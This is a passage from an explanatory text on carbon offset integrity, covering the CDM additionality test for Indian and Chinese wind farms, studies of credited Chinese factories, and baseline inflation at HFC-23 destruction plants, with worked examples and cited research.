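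The council's guidance only partly prevents companies from multiplying savings by an inflated number of sales. The calculation starts from products that the company has sold or that customers are using, and the company must determine whether they meet new or existing demand. This should identify tablets that did not replace desktops, provided somebody finds out what buyers did with their desktops. A company may use data from a sample of customers to support a broader claim, which is reasonable if the sample is representative. For ingredients that the seller cannot trace, the council accepts average usage data. It also allows forward-looking claims, which use a forecast of the number of replacements.

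The gates do least to prevent selective reporting. They admit only products that lower emissions, and companies do not have to add up results across their products. A chemical company could therefore satisfy every gate, report its insulation foam and omit a cheap disposable package that displaced reusable crates. The package would appear in its scope 3 inventory, but the inventory would not show that customers would have emitted less with the crates. The council says a company needs to track its products' negative effects to get a complete picture, but does not make this a condition of claiming the positive ones.

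It also leaves the division of credit between companies optional. The requirement that a component be essential excludes trivial parts, but modules and inverters are both essential, so both suppliers could still claim the whole 100 tonnes. Dividing the tonnes, as ISS suggests, would make the investor's total correct, but any formula for the shares is a convention. Crediting the inverter maker with 20 tonnes would not mean that emissions would have been 20 tonnes higher without that company, since the utility might have bought an identical inverter elsewhere.

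A company can report the same reduction twice. The council gives the example of a car manufacturer that replaces some of its petrol models with low-emission ones. Its scope 3 emissions fall because the cars it sells burn less fuel, and it can also claim avoided emissions for the same cars. The council recommends that companies explain such overlaps to readers.

The same example shows why the guidance would allow many notional claims. On a strict reading, the most likely alternative to one manufacturer's electric car is often another manufacturer's electric car, and the avoided emissions are then close to zero. The council instead uses petrol cars as the reference scenario. It asks what would have happened without the technology, whereas Broekhoff's objection concerns what would have happened without the company's effort. A manufacturer that brings the first affordable electric car to a country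 may pass either test, but one that only wins buyers from other electric car makers can pass the council's test without lowering emissions.

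## The additionality test and wind farms in India and China

A car maker can follow WBCSD's guidance on avoided emissions without showing that its own effort lowered anyone's emissions. Under the stricter Clean Development Mechanism, a project developer could earn credits only by demonstrating additionality, which meant showing that the project depended on the money from those credits. Wind farms are simple enough that researchers could later check how well this test worked by comparing the farms that received credits with those that did not.

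### The steps of the test

A developer first described its project in a design document. An authority in the host country decided whether to approve the project, an auditor checked the document, and the mechanism's Executive Board decided whether to register the project for credits. Developers could propose their own way of demonstrating additionality or use the standard procedure, the CDM Executive Board's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012). In the 2012 version, a developer whose project was the first of its kind could skip most of the procedure. All other developers who used it had to work through four steps.

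The developer started by listing realistic alternatives to the project and removing any that broke the law. For a wind farm, He and Morse's *Lessons from controversy (1)* gives a coal plant, another renewable source or more power from the existing grid as possible alternatives. Another was to build the same wind farm without credits, which the rest of the procedure was meant to rule out.

The next step was the investment analysis. If a project earned nothing except its credits, the developer only had to show that it cost money. Other developers compared their project's return with the returns on the alternatives, or with a benchmark, the minimum return that investors in the sector supposedly expect. The usual measure was the internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly percentage that investors earn on their money over the project's life. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) explain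 in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, a study of Indian wind farms, that a renewable energy project passed if its return was above the benchmark with the income from credits and below it without that income.

In the third step, the barrier analysis, a developer could argue that the project faced an obstacle other than a low return, such as banks that would not lend for an unfamiliar technology. The developer also had to argue that this obstacle would not stop at least one of the alternatives. An earlier version of the CDM Executive Board's procedure let developers use the investment analysis, the barrier analysis or both, so a developer whose project looked too profitable for the investment analysis could rely on a barrier.

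Finally, the developer had to check common practice. If similar projects were already widespread in the region, it had to explain why its own was different. The comparison excluded other projects in the mechanism, so the check was weak wherever credits were common. Huenteler and Chan (2016), in *The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector*, found that 80% of the wind projects built in China between 2007 and 2012 received money through the mechanism, which left few uncredited farms for comparison.

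The CDM Executive Board required auditors, usually called validators, to assess whether all the data, assumptions and justifications behind a claim of additionality were reliable and credible, and to document their conclusions. The developer chose the validator and paid its fee. The Board's ten members then based their decision largely on documents that the developer and the validator had written.

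### How a small change in a forecast changes the result

An example with invented numbers shows how much the test's result depended on the developer's assumptions. A developer plans a 60-megawatt wind farm that will cost $50 million to build and $1 million a year to run for 20 years. It expects to generate 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and sell them for $62 each. That leaves $5.2 million a year after running costs, a return of 8.3%. The return is above the benchmark of 8%, so the farm is worth building without credits and should fail the test.

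The table shows what happens if the developer enters a slightly different forecast. It assumes 0.8 credits per megawatt-hour, at $10 each, over the whole 20 years.

| Forecast in the application | Return without credits | Return with credits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MWh a year at $62 | 8.3% | 10.3% | Fails |
| 95,000 MWh a year at $62 | 7.5% | 9.4% | Passes |
| 100,000 MWh a year at $59 | 7.5% | 9.6% | Passes |

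In the second row, the developer assumes that the farm will generate 18% of its theoretical maximum instead of 19%. Two honest engineers could easily disagree by that much before the farm is built. If the farm later generates more than forecast, the developer can attribute the difference to the wind, and also earns more credits.

The last row differs because a developer often has no control over the price. In many countries the state sets the tariff for wind power. If the state lowers the tariff by $3, a farm that would have failed the additionality test passes, even though the developer has told the truth.

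The procedure includes a sensitivity analysis to check whether the conclusion holds when the assumptions change. The analysis would catch the second forecast, because 5% more output would put the return back above 8%. But developers can adjust several assumptions at once. If this developer also put the construction cost at $52.5 million, the return would be 6.8%, and 5% more output would raise it only to 7.6%. The application would look quite robust even though each assumption was within 5% of the truth.

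### Indian wind farms with and without credits

Around 2000, India had almost no wind power. Analysts thought that high construction costs were the main obstacle and that the mechanism could remove it. By 2013 India's wind capacity had grown more than twentyfold, and farms registered for credits accounted for nearly half of the capacity added since 2000. Calel and colleagues chose India partly because the mechanism seemed likely to work well there.

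They assembled data on 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. They identified each farm's village, estimated its output from hourly weather data and a standard turbine, and calculated its distance from a grid connection.

The researchers compared farms with one another instead of estimating each farm's return, the step that had caused trouble for the official test. If a developer built a farm without credits, it presumably expected the farm to be profitable. Suppose another farm in the same state and year was at least as large, on a site at least as windy and at least as close to the grid. Both could sell power at the same state tariff, but the second would spread its planning costs over more turbines, generate more power from each and need less cable. It should therefore have been more profitable, so its developer would very likely have built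 it without credits too. If it received credits, the researchers called it "blatantly inframarginal", meaning that it clearly did not need the subsidy.

The developer of a 91.8-megawatt farm completed in 2011 at Jangi, in the state of Gujarat, received credits. Another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits that same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The smaller farm was three miles farther from the nearest substation and was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi probably was too.

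Of the 476 credited farms, 257 met this definition, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind projects. The researchers compared this result with a simulated lottery that picked the same number of farms each year at random. In 996 of every 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to blatantly inframarginal farms than the mechanism had. The mechanism did worse than chance because it tended to approve large farms in good locations, which needed help least.

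The 52% is a lower bound because the method identifies a farm only when a worse, uncredited farm exists in the same state and year. It would miss a credited farm, however profitable, if every developer in the state applied for credits or if the only uncredited farm in its state and year was slightly larger. Any uncredited farms missing from the data could only have lowered the count.

The lower bound depends on ranking the farms correctly, though. A credited farm might have had a cost missing from the data, such as a difficult site, and the developer might have made it bigger to compensate. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with stricter definitions. When they required the uncredited farm to be roughly a fifth worse on all three measures, credits to blatantly inframarginal farms fell from 27 million to 16 million. When they required the uncredited farm to be half as large,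 half as windy and twice as far from the grid, more than 5 million remained. Comparing only farms in the same village and year left about 4 million, mainly because few villages had both credited and uncredited farms.

The most generous assumption was that credits had let developers build larger farms, so that only part of each farm would have been built without them. That reduced the figure to 8 million credits, and the lottery then did better than the mechanism only 28% of the time. The comparison with a lottery is therefore less secure than the finding that many credits went to farms that did not need them.

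Another check supports the ranking. The researchers could not find a matching farm for about 200 approved applications, perhaps because the developers never built the farms. If large, windy sites near the grid were actually unprofitable, many of these projects should have looked blatantly inframarginal on paper, but only 6.8% did.

Calel and colleagues assume that buyers used the credits to raise their own emissions, and estimate that the 27 million credits added about 27 million tonnes of CO2 to the atmosphere, roughly what seven coal-fired power stations emit in a year. They also extrapolate to the whole mechanism and get 6.1 billion tonnes, but that estimate is much less reliable because it applies a rate from Indian wind farms to dams, factories and landfills worldwide.

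The study measured only the credits' direct effect on emissions. The credits may also have helped build an industry of turbine suppliers and experienced lenders that benefited later farms. But to cancel out the wasted credits, each credit that went to one of the other farms would have had to cut emissions by 2.12 tonnes instead of one. That would mean those farms were responsible for half of all the wind capacity that India built without credits. The study can't rule this out, but an effect of that size seems unlikely.

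### The dispute over Chinese wind tariffs

In China, the argument was about the tariff the state paid for wind power. The Executive Board rejected ten Chinese wind farms in December 2009 after noticing that this tariff had fallen, but later admitted that it had rejected two of them by mistake (Chestney and Szabo, 2010). Murray reported in *CDM crackdown continues as board rejects fresh Chinese wind projects* that the Board approved 32 Chinese wind farms in February 2010 and rejected six more. That made 14 rejections, not counting the two mistakes. Buyers had until then regarded Chinese wind as one of the safest sources of credits.

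AFP (2009) cited a Chinese newspaper's report that the Board was concerned China had deliberately lowered tariffs so that its wind farms would qualify. A lower tariff saves money for whoever pays it in China and pushes the farms' expected returns below the benchmark, so foreign buyers of credits make up part of the difference. If China did this, it would have been replacing its own support for wind power with other countries' money, and farms it would have supported anyway would have earned credits.

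The Board's records showed tariffs falling in some provinces, which gave it some reason to suspect that China was cutting them to obtain credits. But Lex de Jonge, a former head of the Board, said that the Board did not know whether this was the reason and had asked developers for more information. Tariffs would also be expected to fall if turbines were getting cheaper. The developers could not settle the question, because the government set the tariffs. In Efstathiou and Carr (2010), *China, Not UN, Controls Carbon Offsets, Stanford Says*, Richard Morse, then a researcher at Stanford University, pointed out that the Board had to rely on data from China to judge Chinese projects.

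Morse and his colleague Gang He looked for signs of manipulation in the tariffs of registered wind projects up to November 2009. They reported in *Overcoming imperfections of China's wind tariffs* (2011), an article on the website of the Singapore conference SIEW, that prices had "not dramatically shifted lower" and that the available evidence did not suggest gaming by the government. Their charts cover only projects that passed the test, and a government would need to lower the tariff only a little to bring a borderline farm under the benchmark. The evidence therefore counts against a large deliberate cut, but not against small ones. Morse and He thought that the rules made manipulation possible but provided no way to prove it.

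Evwind's *CDM Executive Board turns against renewable energy development* reports that the Global Wind Energy Council and the International Emissions Trading Association accused the Board of acting without evidence, ignoring evidence from the parties, and contradicting its own guidance on perverse incentives. The trading association also wanted the Board to raise the matter with the Chinese government instead of punishing developers. This was a fair point, though both groups had members who stood to lose money from the rejections.

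This guidance is known as the E+/E- rule. Without it, a government that introduced a wind subsidy would make its wind farms profitable and so disqualify them from credits, which would discourage it from introducing the subsidy. The Board therefore left such national policies out of the baseline, and a developer could then, in principle, calculate its return as if the subsidy did not exist. But this meant that farms could earn credits even if the subsidy alone would have paid for them. He and Morse call this conflict the "offsetter's paradox" and wondered why the Board had not applied its own rule to China.

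Carbon Market Watch's *Fresh food for thought needed to control additionality related to national policies* (2010) describes the same dilemma from the perspective of the mechanism's critics. If the Board approved farms after a tariff cut, it would issue credits that represented no emissions reduction and reward governments for withdrawing support for clean power. If it rejected them, it would penalize developers for a decision made by the Chinese government.

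The Chinese applications had another weakness besides the tariff. He and Morse read the design documents of 143 Chinese wind projects registered by the Board by the end of 2009. Almost none compared wind with coal, even though coal supplied about 80% of the electricity. Government policy restricted the building of coal plants smaller than 135 megawatts, so a small coal plant was not a lawful alternative to a wind farm. Returns on coal power would have been a poor benchmark anyway, because state-owned companies ran the sector to keep electricity cheap and might earn little or nothing.

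Most of the documents instead used a benchmark return of 8%, from an official Chinese guideline of 2002. He and Morse found no explanation for the choice of 8%. Developers kept using it while the government restructured the electricity industry and the economy grew by more than 8% a year, partly because earlier applicants had passed with it. In the invented example above, a benchmark of 8.5% would have let the honest developer pass, and one of 7% would have caught the developer who understated only output. The researchers' Stanford paper, *Making Carbon Offsets Work in the Developing World*, concluded that it had become almost impossible to determine whether credits from Chinese wind were additional.

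Later evidence from China agrees with the Indian study. Huenteler and Chan matched credited Chinese wind farms with uncredited ones on all the characteristics they could observe, and more than half of the credited farms had a close match. They also modelled the farms' returns and found that the average and spread were strikingly similar in both groups. If credits had been decisive, the credited farms should have been less profitable before counting the credits. This evidence is weaker than the Indian evidence because it comes from a conference abstract and depends on the one farm in five that went without credits. Calel and colleagues had considered studying China but could not identify any wind projects without credits. Neither team could estimate how much credit revenue had helped the industry as a whole.

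### The study for the European Commission

Researchers from the German Öko-Institut and three other organisations wrote the broadest assessment of the mechanism, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), for the European Commission. They examined the general rules, including the investment analysis, the barrier analysis and the common practice check, and sampled real projects to see how developers had applied them. For each main type of project, they judged how likely the projects were to be additional and whether the baselines overstated the reductions. They then weighted these judgements by the number of credits each type could supply between 2013 and 2020.

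| Likelihood that reductions are additional and not overestimated | Share of projects | Share of potential credits, 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 73% |
| High | 2% | 7% |

The remaining projects and credits fell in between. The researchers considered some project types, including wind power, unlikely to be additional, and others much more likely to be.

A project had to meet two conditions to get a high rating, so the 85% includes projects that may have been additional but claimed too many tonnes. The Kleinman Center's *Why did the Clean Development Mechanism produce low quality carbon offsets*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania, leaves out the second condition when it reports that only 7% of the projected credits had a high likelihood of being additional.

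The ratings are also expert judgements about types of project, not measurements of individual ones. Calel and colleagues point out, in discussing earlier research on the mechanism, that showing developers had no good evidence of additionality does not show that their projects would have gone ahead anyway. This limit also applies to the ratings. For Indian wind farms, the study by Calel and colleagues supplies some of the missing proof, and its results are consistent with the rating Cames and colleagues gave wind power.

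The campaign group Carbon Market Watch went further than the study in *The Clean Development Mechanism* (2018), concluding from it that the use of the credits had increased global emissions, by more than 650 million tonnes in the European Union alone. An increase is plausible, but any total in tonnes requires turning a judgement about likelihood into a count of bad credits. A project with a low rating may still have avoided some emissions.

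Cames and colleagues did not think better rules could solve the whole problem, because they considered many of the shortcomings inherent to crediting. The main ones were that additionality is hard to assess with certainty and that developers know more than regulators. They recommended that buyers purchase credits only from the few project types highly likely to deliver real reductions, and from existing projects that would stop cutting emissions if the payments ended. Their study also has a chapter on sector-wide baselines, which avoid some of these arguments about individual projects.

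### Credited factories in China

Wind farms generate clean electricity whoever pays for them, but credits for factories carried a further risk, because a factory that becomes more efficient may produce more. Chen, Ryan and Xu studied Chinese manufacturers that earned credits, mostly for recovering waste heat, using energy more efficiently or switching fuels. They combined the mechanism's records with administrative data on fuel use and output, and compared these manufacturers with similar firms that had not taken part. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that the participating firms had projected a 20% fall in emissions when they applied. Their emissions instead rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at firms whose applications the Board had rejected.

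The study's model attributes 70% of this rise to selection, meaning that fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval. These firms would have grown, and emitted more, without the mechanism. The model attributes the remaining 30% to the new equipment, which made production cheaper and encouraged the firms to expand. If the model is right, the mechanism itself raised the firms' emissions by around 15 percentage points. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so there is no sign of the promised reduction even after allowing for growth.

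A fast-growing firm has its own reasons to buy new equipment, so selection matters for the additionality test. The Board was supposed to reject investments that would pay for themselves, and it did reject some, but the firms it approved grew faster than the ones it turned down. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025), the working paper behind the summary, the climate damage from the extra emissions is four times as large as the gains to the firms that sold the credits and the companies that bought them.

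### Why the test failed

The developer knew the site, the suppliers' quotations and the bank's terms, while the reviewers had only the developer's account of them. The developer could earn credits by convincing the reviewers that the project was a poor investment. It might therefore have to persuade its bank that the project would make money and then persuade the Board that it would not. Calel and colleagues cite an American diplomatic cable from Mumbai, later published by WikiLeaks, with evidence that Indian developers had to arrange their loans before applying for credits. If so, most of the projects that reached the test were ones that lenders already considered sound.

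The host country had little reason to object, because the credits brought in foreign money. According to the same cable, R. K. Sethi, a senior official of India's approving authority and chairman of the Executive Board, said publicly that the authority took the project developer "at his word" on additionality. The authority itself aimed to choose projects that contributed to India's development, which favoured large farms in windy places. Calel and colleagues found 124 wind farms that developers built even though their applications had failed. Only 43% of these would have counted as blatantly inframarginal, compared with 54% of the farms that received credits. The Indian authority had therefore been favouring the stronger farms.

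That left the checking to the validators, who worked for the developers. Four companies handled more than 70% of applications, and a strict one risked losing its clients to the other three. The cable describes one validator urging companies to find "innovative" ways to qualify. A diplomat's account of a seminar is not strong evidence by itself, but the Board also found problems in its spot checks. At DNV, one of the four, it found no proof that qualified experts had worked on the validations. When an independent organisation graded the main validators from A to F, none of the four got better than a D. Validators forwarded practically every application that the host country had approved.

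The Executive Board made the final decision and approved more than 95% of requests. In 2012, the last year of the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, it had to decide on nearly 15 applications a day. Its members came from countries that bought or sold credits, and a study of 1,000 early projects found that their decisions favoured applications from their own countries. In the Chinese dispute, the Board challenged a tariff figure it distrusted, but it had no independent source for the figure and could not prove its suspicion.

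Calel and colleagues identified more than half of the credited Indian wind farms as not needing the credits, using three facts that a developer could not easily misstate: the farm's size, its distance from the grid and the wind at its location. The Board could have collected the same facts and refused credits to any farm that was better on all three than a farm built without credits. In India, this would have been cheaper and stricter than arguing over returns. It would have been of little use in China, where so many wind farms received credits that hardly any uncredited ones were left for comparison.

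## Baseline inflation in the destruction of HFC-23

Wind farm developers could influence the additionality test through the forecasts in their applications. Factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 could influence their credits more directly, through how they ran their plants. The more of the waste gas HFC-23 a factory produced, the more it could destroy and the larger the reduction it could claim. This is an example of baseline inflation, which means raising the baseline, on paper or in practice, to claim a larger reduction.

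By July 2015 the Clean Development Mechanism had issued 540 million credits, about a third of its total, to just 19 HFC-23 destruction projects, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016), a discussion paper by Munnings, Leard and Bento from the research institute Resources for the Future.

### How a waste gas earned credits

Manufacturers use HCFC-22 in air conditioners and refrigerators, and as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Making HCFC-22 also produces an unwanted gas, HFC-23. In UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*, the mechanism's expert methodology panel, which advised the Executive Board, gave the usual range as 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a proportion called the waste rate. Operators can lower the waste rate by adjusting conditions in the reactor, and they normally have a reason to,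 because producing HFC-23 wastes raw materials. They cannot lower it to zero, but they can burn the gas at more than 1,200°C, which destroys almost all of it. The main producers in industrialised countries were already doing this voluntarily, while factories in developing countries released the gas into the air.

The Kyoto Protocol counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. The crediting formula in UNFCCC's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, slightly simplified, was:

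credits = (HFC-23 destroyed − HFC-23 the law required the plant to destroy) × 11,700 − emissions from the destruction process − leakage

Host countries typically had no such law, so the second term was zero. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 releases about 0.63 tonnes of CO2, which is trivial compared with the 11,700 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from venting it. The number of credits therefore depended almost entirely on how much gas was burned. The Board treated any destruction beyond the legal minimum as additional, so developers did not have to argue about investment returns as wind farm developers did. That was reasonable, since a factory had nothing to gain from burning the gas without credits. It was harder to determine how much gas the factory would have produced without them.

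The Board tried to prevent factories from producing gas for the credits with three limits, all based on the years 2000 to 2004:

- A plant had to have operated for at least three of those years and to have stayed in operation from 2005 until the project began, so nobody could build a new factory for the credits.
- It could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual output in the last three years of that period.
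- The waste rate it could claim was the lowest of its three most recent annual rates up to 2004, and never more than 3%. If the plant lacked the data, the rate was 1.5%.

According to Munnings and colleagues, the HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, but the baselines used data up to the end of 2004. Operators could raise the limit on output more easily than the limit on the waste rate, because one busy year was enough to raise the output limit, while the waste limit was set by the year with the lowest rate.

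Once the limits were set, a plant that ran below its permitted waste rate earned fewer credits than it could have. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, within its output limit, and may claim a waste rate of up to 3%. The table uses a credit price of €10, the market price given in Wara's 2008 law review article, *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*.

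| Waste rate | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Value at €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 t | 3.51 million | €35.1 million |
| 1.5% | 150 t | 1.755 million | €17.55 million |

HCFC-22 sold for about €1.60 a kilogram at the end of 2005, so the plant's whole output would bring in €16 million. Running at 3% instead of 1.5% would earn it an extra €17.55 million, more than it would make from selling the refrigerant. By Wara's cost estimate, destroying the 300 tonnes would cost about €0.9 million.

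The plant would burn the extra 150 tonnes of HFC-23, so the harm would come from the buyers, who could use the extra credits to emit 1.755 million tonnes of CO2 above their limits.

### Early warnings

Öko-Institut (2005) warned that credits could bring in more money than HCFC-22 cost to make, and that companies might build plants only to earn credits. The Board's rule on the age of plants dealt with the second danger, but it left newer plants without any payment for destroying their HFC-23, and Wara expected them to keep releasing it.

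The chemical company DuPont ran a plant in the United States with a waste rate as low as 1.3%, and it urged the Board to credit no more than that. Project developers replied that factories in developing countries could not match that rate. The Board settled on 3%, roughly the average that such factories reported. According to Wara, the Board had data from only two plants when it decided.

Wara suspected that factories had already inflated their baselines by 2004. He noted that the waste rates participating plants reported for the baseline years averaged 2.99%, almost exactly the 3% maximum, but this is weak evidence because the Board had chosen 3% as a typical figure. His stronger evidence was the growth in output. Analysts had expected HCFC-22 output in developing countries to grow by 33% from 2002 to 2004, but at the participating plants it grew by 50%. Some of these plants could switch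 between HCFC-22 and other gases, so they could have raised output for a year or two fairly easily. Wara acknowledged that he could not tell whether the plants were responding to demand for the refrigerant or to the prospect of credits.

The Chinese government took 65% of the credit revenue as tax. In the example above, the tax would leave the plant with about €12.3 million, less than it earned from the refrigerant. But Wara calculated that above €15 a credit, producing the gas for the credits alone would again make sense, and prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

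The tax also gave China a reason not to regulate the gas. Under the baseline formula, a law requiring factories to destroy all their HFC-23 would have eliminated the credits and the government's tax revenue from them. Subsidies for wind power had created a similar conflict.

The credits were also an expensive way to destroy the gas. The 19 plants were expected to earn 81.8 million credits a year, worth more than €800 million at €10 each. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, and preferred that an international fund pay for it directly.

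### Periods with and without credits

Wara could compare the plants only with a forecast for the industry. Later, the monitoring reports that plants submitted to claim credits made a better comparison possible. A plant that reached its annual output limit early could earn no more credits until its next crediting year, so for some months it had no reason to produce extra waste gas. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. Total output of HCFC-22 also seemed to depend mainly on the mechanism's rules.

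Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to change the crediting rules, includes figures for individual plants. It covers 17 projects that had received credits and more than 160 of their monitoring reports. In two of the reporting periods, the plant had already used up its output limit and could not claim any credits.

Changshu Haike, a plant in China, could not earn credits from December 2008 to April 2009. Its waste rates in the baseline years had been 1.87%, 1.64% and 1.84%, so it could claim up to the lowest, 1.64%. It ran above that rate while it was earning credits, but averaged 1.1% during the five months without them. The methodology panel noted that the plant's HCFC-22 output was in the typical range during those months, so unusual production does not explain the drop. If the plant would have run at 1.1% all along, about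 a third of its credits were for gas that it would not otherwise have produced. The only other such case, the Quimobásicos plant in Mexico, also ran at a much lower waste rate when it could not earn credits.

Two plants are a small sample, and the panel pointed out that waste rates vary with a plant's load and the age of its catalyst. But other plants' records suggest the same thing. During the crediting years, eleven plants ran at or just above the highest waste rate for which they could claim credits. Carbon Market Watch argued that this was very unlikely to be chance, because most plants' rates had varied much more between 2000 and 2004. Another plant's waste rate was below the limit in its first reporting period and above it in every later one, possibly because the operator had noticed the lost revenue.

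HCFC-22 output also followed the crediting rules. The panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the limit on output eligible for credits. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. A plant that stops when the credits run out probably makes little money from the refrigerant itself.

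Not every operator behaved this way. At three plants the waste rate moved above and below the limit, and two plants produced less HCFC-22 than they could have claimed for. Carbon Market Watch suggested that these operators either did not know about the incentive or did not want to exploit it.

### The Russian plants

The Kyoto Protocol's other crediting programme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries with their own emissions targets, including Russia. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised production of the waste gases to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have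 led to GHG cuts*.

Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two plants produced more waste gas without a corresponding increase in their main products, so rising demand for those products does not fully explain the extra gas. The Russian evidence is therefore more direct than Wara's growth figures.

Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point out that production of the gas rose as soon as the plants could earn credits from it. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, disputed the findings.

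Under the safeguards, a Chinese plant could claim credits only up to its historical waste rate, with a maximum of 3%, however much HFC-23 it produced. The Russian plants removed their safeguards and then increased their HFC-23 production, so they could earn credits on far more of it.

### Reductions that earned no credits

The limits could also work against a plant. Suppose the plant in the example would have made 15,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 anyway, at a waste rate of 3%, but its output limit is 10,000 tonnes. If it destroys all 450 tonnes of its HFC-23, it earns credits for only 300. The other 150 tonnes are a real reduction that nobody can use to justify emissions elsewhere. The methodology panel had seen plants destroy HFC-23 above their limits.

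Munnings and colleagues argued that critics had counted only the excess credits and ignored these uncredited reductions. They studied 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013, and compared the gas credited to each plant with estimates of what it would have released without the mechanism. The table below shows their main results in tonnes of HFC-23. The credited total is 41,527 tonnes in every row.

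| Assumed emissions without credits | Credited but not reduced | Reduced but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: plants gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Middle: growth of 4.6% a year until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: emissions almost triple between 2002 and 2013 | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They thought the middle row was the likely one, which would mean the two errors cancelled out. They concluded that a ban based only on claims of over-crediting was probably unfounded.

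Their accounting is right in principle, because uncredited reductions in one place can offset excess credits in another. But the size of each error depends on the emissions they assume, and that assumption is also a baseline. The low row is hard to believe, because they knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed an incinerator without the mechanism. The high row is also doubtful, because they took its growth rate from a forecast for all developing countries, which includes gas from factories not yet built, and applied it to existing plants.

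The middle row rests on one industry expert's view of how much an existing plant might grow, and its result is sensitive to small changes in that figure. If the plants would have released 10% less gas than the row assumes, the mechanism issued about 48 million credits too many, and if they would have released 10% more, about 49 million tonnes of reductions went uncredited. The row also makes no allowance for a falling waste rate, although Changshu Haike's rate fell by a third when its credits stopped. Munnings and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which two plants that cut production sharply at their limits would have released nothing without credits. In that case, the middle row shows a net increase of 2,736 tonnes of HFC-23, equal to about 32 million credits.

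Some plants very probably inflated their claims, but the data cannot show whether the programme as a whole raised emissions, so the evidence does not support either side's broader conclusion.

### The revised method and the European ban

The Board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to CDM Watch (2011), later renamed Carbon Market Watch. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the method on its website, according to the campaign group EIA (2010).

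Late that year the Board issued 12 of the projects another 17.8 million credits, worth about €209 million at the market price. The Board's chairman, Clifford Mahlung, told reporters that the method could produce too many credits but that "we couldn't conclude that any of the projects actually did overproduce". He also argued, in Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*, that without the mechanism all the gas would go into the atmosphere.

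That second argument is the weakness Calel (2011) described in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider with the same main title. Calel modelled it as a game in which an operator first decides whether to produce the gas, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits for destroying it. Once the gas exists, a Board that cares about the climate does better by paying for its destruction than by letting the factory release it. The operator knows this and produces the gas, even if the Board has threatened to refuse credits. A more accurate baseline would not help, since the Board would issue them even if it knew that the gas existed only because of the credits. Calel proposed either enabling the Board to commit to refusing or paying for the destruction from a fund.

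The Board tightened the baseline. CDM Watch reported in May 2011 that the panel had offered the Board a choice between maximum waste rates of 1% and 1.4%. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%, calculating that a plant with its incinerator already in place would still profit from destroying the gas at a credit price of $1. The Board chose 1%, which would cut the credits earned by the plant in the example above from 3.51 million to 1.17 million.

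Since 1% is below the lowest rate that any of these plants had recorded, an operator would gain nothing by generating more HFC-23. A smaller incentive to produce more HCFC-22 remained, because at €10 a credit each kilogram would still bring in €1.17 in credits, compared with a selling price of about €1.60.

The new rules also rewarded plants for destroying gas that the old rules ignored. Under UNFCCC's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, a plant could claim an extra 0.2 percentage points if it also destroyed gas from production lines that were too new to earn credits. It had to destroy at least as much of this gas as the bonus let it claim. To stop operators from building lines for the bonus, at least one uncredited line had to have started up before 2011.

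The tighter limit came late. Carbon Market Watch expected it to apply mostly or only when projects renewed their crediting periods, and the first periods for the 12 plants in the Resources for the Future study ended between 2013 and 2016. By then the largest market had closed, because the European Commission had barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. New Zealand had imposed a similar ban in December 2012. These bans did not depend on the Board, whose ability to refuse credits Calel had doubted.

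The bans removed both the reason to inflate the baseline and the payment for destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release about 112 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year if they stopped destroying it. In January 2016, Munnings and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the plants would renew their projects and keep the incinerators running. China had approved HFC-23 credits for use in its own pilot carbon markets and had shown some willingness to subsidise the registered plants, but not the newer factories outside the mechanism. Later that year, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. The amendment requires countries to ensure that HFC-23 from these factories is destroyed as far as practicable.

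## Standardized baselines under the Clean Development Mechanism and the Paris Agreement

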